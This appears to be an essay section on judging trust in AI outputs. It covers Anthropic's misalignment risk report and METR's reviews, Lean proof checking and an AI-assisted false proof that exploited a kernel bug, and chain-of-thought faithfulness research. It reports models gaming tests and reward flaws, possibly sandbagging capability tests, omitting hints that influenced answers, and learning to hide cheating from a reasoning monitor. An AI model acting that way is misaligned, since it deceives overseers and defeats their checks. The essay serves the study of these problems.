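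### Judging Anthropic's models

In August 2026 Anthropic had to make a judgement of this kind about its own models. Its *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, as "low". The company had previously rated this risk "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Part of Anthropic's argument is that its models are very unlikely to have a severe misalignment that affects everything they do and that nobody has noticed. It supports this with four claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments in which people deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the way it trained the current models, and tests of those models. From each claim alone, Anthropic concludes only that such a misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence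 can add up to a strong case, but only if they would not all fail together. As an invented example, if each of the four independently had a 30 percent chance of missing the problem, all four would miss it less than 1 percent of the time. If they shared a weakness, such as models that behave well whenever they suspect a test, the chance could be as high as 30 percent. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its report, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

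METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent one. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

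That last doubt is the most serious, because a method that gives the same result whether the risk is high or low provides no evidence about it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company's methods would lead it to report a low risk 95 percent of the time if the risk were low and 80 percent of the time if it were high. By Bayes' rule, a report of low risk multiplies the odds that the risk is low by 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2. Someone who initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that the risk was low would raise that to 54 percent.

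The reviewers had limited evidence themselves. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version contained examples that the public one left out, which made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge it. The withheld examples are a good argument for this, because someone who read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much.

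In November METR published a review of another part of the report, about the risk that AI will speed up AI research, this time with extensive access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

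METR's reason for its October conclusion was sensible. An employer who knows little about a new clerk's honesty can still let him handle small sums, because the clerk can't do much damage with them. This reassurance depends far less on the models' record of good behaviour than Anthropic's argument does. It still depends on tests of what the models can do, which a model might deliberately do badly on. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes. The reassurance also weakens with each more capable model, even if every model passes the same tests.

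## Checking the answer or the stated reasoning instead of the mechanism

People need a system's record only when they can't check the answer itself. If a clerk says he has found two numbers that multiply to give a certain 200-digit number, anyone with a computer can multiply them to check, whether he worked them out or guessed.

### Finding an idea and justifying it

At least since Hans Reichenbach's *Experience and Prediction* (1938), philosophers of science have distinguished how someone came to think of an idea, the context of discovery, from the reasons for accepting it, the context of justification. Popper drew the same distinction and left the study of discovery to psychologists. The usual example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said that the ring shape of the benzene molecule came to him as he dozed and saw a snake seize its own tail. He could not have inferred that shape from the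 snake by any rule, but chemists accepted the ring because it explained which compounds benzene can form.

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that opaque networks can suggest ideas that scientists then justify by other means. In one of his cases, mathematicians wanted to know whether the geometric properties of knots are related to their algebraic ones. They trained a network to predict an algebraic property called the signature from a knot's geometric measurements. It was right about 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, which suggested that the two were connected. Three of the measurements contributed most to the network's success. The mathematicians used these to write a conjecture, found knots that violated it, and corrected it into a theorem, which they proved without relying on the network.

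In his other case, a network predicted where earthquake aftershocks would occur much better than the existing theory did, with an AUC of 0.85 compared with 0.583. Geophysicists compared its predictions with known physical quantities and found that three previously neglected ones accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo showed that a simple formula with two adjustable numbers could match the network's score, so the researchers may not have needed a network. This doesn't weaken Duede's argument, because the case for the three quantities didn't depend on the network being the best possible predictor.

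The argument does not apply when the output is itself the finding. A doctor who acts on a network's diagnosis, for example, has no proof or theory to rely on instead. Duede thinks that such outputs need a justification that only transparency can currently provide, and that a good score on test data is not enough. Reliabilists disagree with him about the test data, but they can accept his main point that opacity does no harm when something else justifies the result.

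This setting suits Stich's claim but supports it only weakly. The steps that produce a guess can be completely irrational, but discarding the guesses that fail is still what Popper recommended.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Suppose a generator gives a right answer once in 1,000 tries, and a checker accepts every right answer. If the checker never accepts a wrong one, the generator's low accuracy only makes it slower to find a right answer. On average, finding one takes 1,000 checks. That is about 17 minutes if each check takes a second, but it is impractical if each check is a five-year drug trial.

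Now suppose the checker wrongly accepts 1 percent of wrong answers. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 are right and 99,900 are wrong. The checker accepts all of the first group and 999 of the second, so the share of accepted answers that are right is:

100 ÷ (100 + 999) = 0.091

A checker that is right about 99 percent of the time has produced a pile of answers that are 91 percent wrong. The calculation is Bayes' rule again, with the generator's success rate as the prior, and the result depends heavily on that rate:

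| How often the generator is right | Accepted answers that are right, if the checker passes 1% of wrong ones | If it passes 0.01% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99.99% |

The generator's quality therefore matters whenever the checker is imperfect. The checker in Sampson's learner was imperfect because it accepted any wrong grammar that fit the sentences heard so far.

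Two checkers that each wrongly accept 1 percent are together as good as the one in the last column only if their mistakes are independent, and language models' mistakes are not. The table also assumes that the generator doesn't exploit the checker's weaknesses, as a model trained to get high scores from its grader might.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has the best checkers. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For the table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables have more products, but the only difference is still that the determinant subtracts some of the products that the permanent adds.

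That small difference greatly affects how many operations the known methods need. A computer can find the determinant of a table with 20 rows in a few thousand operations, without writing out the roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. Nobody has found a comparably fast method for the permanent, and the best known methods take roughly twice as long for each extra row. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the conjecture implies no comparably fast method exists if one can only add and multiply. Anthropic's model proved that the number of operations for n rows must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power of a constant times (log n)^(4/3), which eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, even n¹⁰⁰. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3.

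Both companies also published versions for Lean, a language in which every step of a proof is explicit enough for a program to check. Anthropic's version runs to about 73,000 lines in 324 files, according to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026). Lean's kernel, the comparatively small program that does the checking, accepts a proof only if each step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on how the model thought of a step, or whether it tried a million others first. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that this check certifies the proofs well beyond what a journal would normally demand.

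The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains what a user must do to get this assurance. It distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may contain tricks, and groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. For an honest proof, it is usually enough to check that Lean reports no errors and to list the axioms used, because a gap in the argument appears in that list as an extra axiom. For a possibly malicious proof, someone trustworthy first writes a separate file containing only the statement to prove. A tool called comparator then checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement, with the same definitions. In its strictest mode, comparator also runs the proof through several independently written kernels.

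The precautions are reasonable, because Lean's kernel has had faults too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, produced with AI assistance. Lean accepted it, but *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that it exploited a bug, which Lean's developers fixed within an hour of receiving a report that isolated it. A separate checker, nanoda, did not share the bug. However, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) warns that one false proof could exploit different bugs in two checkers at once, as Kumar demonstrated, so the checkers' errors are not quite independent if somebody is looking for them.

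Even with a perfect kernel, people would still have to check that a statement says what its author meant, because Lean can confirm only that the statement has a proof. Suppose the definition of a permitted calculation accidentally left out multiplication. No permitted calculation could then produce ad + bc, so the statement that the permanent has no short calculation would be true but worthless, and Lean would accept a proof of it. In a discussion preserved in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), Lean users noticed a real mistake of this kind. A file defined the solution of a problem without putting any condition on the solution's domain, so anyone could "solve" the problem on an empty set, where the requirements hold automatically. *Proof Assistants in the Age of AI*, by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, lists reading definitions and understanding theorem statements among the tasks that remain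 with people. For VP ≠ VNP, people would need to read the definitions of the table, the permanent and the permitted operations, which is far less work than reading 73,000 lines.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", because he doesn't know that they are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. He is right that accepting a result because Lean verified it is different from understanding its proof, and mathematicians want understanding as well as truth. But Lean is an unusual authority, because anyone can inspect every step of the proofs it checks. Most mathematicians already rely on theorems whose proofs they have never read, and have only other people's word that those proofs work.

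### Where nobody can check the answer

Few questions outside mathematics and programming have a checker like this. A forecast can eventually be checked against what happened, but that is too late for anyone who has to act on it, and a single outcome is little evidence of whether the forecast was good. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.7 and the event doesn't happen, the probability may still have been right. It takes about 100 such forecasts to tell a true rate of 70 percent from one of 60 percent.

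Doctors can confirm some diagnoses with a biopsy or by waiting, but a biopsy carries risks, and waiting can allow the harm that the diagnosis was meant to prevent. Tests can also give wrong results. If a condition is rare, most positive results can be wrong, for the same reason that most of the answers the imperfect checker accepted were wrong.

Policy advice is even harder to check, because people see the results of only one choice. Suppose a town follows a model's advice to raise bus fares, and 5 percent fewer people take the bus the next year. The number might have dropped by 10 percent if the town had left fares alone. Even a perfect record of results would leave out what would have happened otherwise. Whether the advice was good also depends on what the town wants, which no measurement can settle.

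People often ask for reasons in these cases, and many current language models supply them in a long chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps written before the answer. A reader can treat the chain of thought as an argument and check each step herself. If the argument is complete, it doesn't matter whether the model reached its answer that way, just as it doesn't matter how someone found a proof that Lean has checked. She can also treat the chain of thought as a report of what led the model to its answer. She needs such a report when the argument is incomplete, because she then has to take some judgements on trust. If a model's answer is that one drug suits a patient better "on balance", she will want to know whether the model weighed the side effects or was influenced by a remark in the prompt about which drug the doctor prefers.

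Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it corresponds to the process that produced the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was unfaithful, since it described carrying the one when it had done something else. But it gave that explanation after answering. Steps that a model writes before answering could be more faithful, because the later steps and the answer can depend on them.

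### Right answers after irrelevant steps

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the content of such steps matters. Ordinary reasoning text is too vague to mark as valid or invalid, so the study used mazes. The task was to give a legal path from a start to a goal on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. A*, a standard search procedure, solves these mazes by exploring the most promising squares first. It can print a record of every square it considers, and a program can check every line of that record.

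The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One network saw only mazes and solutions. Another saw the correct A* record before each solution. A third saw records that the researchers had swapped between mazes, so that each solution followed a search of some unrelated maze. All three then attempted 1,000 new mazes of each of several kinds:

| Kind of maze | Trained on solutions only | With correct records | With swapped records |
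|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Similar, with many short dead ends | 6.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| Long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Caves with loops | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |

The network trained on swapped records never produced a valid record with a correct solution, yet it solved slightly more mazes of the familiar kind than the one trained on correct records. With another set of training mazes, the network trained on swapped records solved 95.4 percent of the caves, while the one trained on correct records solved 62.1 percent.

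Valmeekam and colleagues applied reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever leads to correct solutions, to the networks from the second set. On mazes like those in training, the network that had learned from correct records went from solving 56.2 percent to solving 89.1 percent, but the share of its correct solutions that came with a valid record fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent.

One part of their evidence is weaker than they suggest. They argue that even a network trained on correct records doesn't use them properly, because its records become less reliable on longer problems. On the longest problems, only 51.8 percent of correct solutions had a valid record. But these records have around 850 lines, and a single wrong line makes a whole record invalid, so an average of one wrong line in 1,300 would be enough to produce that figure. And on mazes of the kind it was trained on, the main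 network of this type had a valid record for 97.7 percent of its correct solutions.

The swapped records are much harder to explain away. They show that a network can benefit from writing steps that don't mean what they seem to mean. The extra tokens may simply let the network do more computation before it answers. Jacob Pfau and two colleagues found in 2024 that transformers could learn to solve certain problems if they wrote a row of dots before the answer, but failed if they had to answer immediately. But all of these networks were small and trained for one job. A large language model has learned from a great deal of text in which the steps do bear on the conclusion, so it may use its steps differently.

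### What the written reasoning leaves out

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with a hint about the answer. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Others were more dubious, such as a file that seemed to contain the marking scheme. When a model switched to the option in the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it 25 percent of the time and R1 39 percent.

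Silence is therefore weak evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a hint affected an answer, and that a model mentions the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it had an effect and never otherwise. If the model doesn't mention the hint, the probability that it had an effect is:

(0.5 × 0.75) ÷ (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) = 0.43

She has read pages of reasoning, and her suspicion has hardly changed. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where exploiting a flaw in the scoring earned rewards. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99 percent of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2 percent of cases.

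Models can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes tests with pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time, sometimes by changing the facts they cited. The rate was 13 percent for GPT-4o mini, 0.37 percent for R1 and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote out its thinking. These results are much more encouraging for the reasoning models, but the tests count only biases that produce a contradiction, so they would miss a model whose biased answers are consistent with each other.

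The figures depend a good deal on the method. James Chua and Owain Evans found in 2025 that R1 mentioned a hint 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a DeepSeek model without the same training in reasoning. According to the review in *Lie to Me* (2026), they used only hints about what somebody else believed. The same review describes a 2023 study in which Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10 percent of the time on some sets of questions and more than 60 percent of the time on a set of algebra problems, so a model's faithfulness can vary with the task.

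It also matters which text people read. Reasoning models usually write a private draft and then a tidier answer for the user. *Lie to Me* cites work suggesting that the drafts may be more faithful than the answers, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the same divergence in open-weight models. A user who sees only the final answer may therefore miss the more informative text.

### When a model has to write its steps down

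There is good reason to think that written steps are sometimes necessary, because a transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces each token, which limits how many operations it can carry out in sequence. Suppose somebody shuffles five cups hundreds of times and a network has to say where each one ended up. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that a transformer with few layers fails at problems of this type if it has to answer immediately, but can solve them if it writes down the cups' positions after each move. Writing dots instead would not help, because each new position depends on the previous one, which a dot doesn't record.

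On such problems, the written steps must carry information that the answer depends on, but people may not be able to read that information. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes treating reasoning tokens as a record of a calculation's current state, which the model needs in order to continue, rather than as an explanation of the calculation. Similarly, a shopkeeper who writes "pears" whenever he means apples can still keep his accounts straight, but a stranger who took his notes literally would draw the wrong conclusions.

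In practice, the words in current models' written reasoning mostly seem to have their ordinary meaning. Sydney Von Arx, Amy Deng and colleagues at METR repeated the hint experiment in 2025 with hints that took some work to use, such as a calculation that gave the right option. When a model could not do the calculation without writing it out, its reasoning almost always showed that it had used the hint. They concluded that the earlier studies had measured something less worrying than it appeared, because a model can follow a simple hint without any reasoning to report. This seems right for elaborate plans, which people most want to catch. It is less reassuring about a simple bias, which can affect a diagnosis or a piece of advice without any written steps. It also becomes less reassuring as models get better at doing things without writing them out.

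Valmeekam and colleagues draw the stricter conclusion that it is unwise to rely on reasoning text for safety until somebody shows that it corresponds to what happens inside the model. They would prefer a third party to verify the answers. That is clearly better where such a verifier exists, but there isn't one for the fare rise or the choice of drug. In those cases, reading an imperfect report of the model's reasoning may be better than reading none.

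The best evidence that reading a model's stated reasoning can be useful comes from OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). Bowen Baker and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making a program exit before its tests could fail. They used a second, weaker model as a monitor to detect the cheating. It caught 60 percent of cases when it was given only the first model's actions, and 95 percent when it was also given the reasoning, which often included an explicit plan to cheat. The researchers then penalised the first model during training whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it, and the monitor missed most of the cases it would have caught before.
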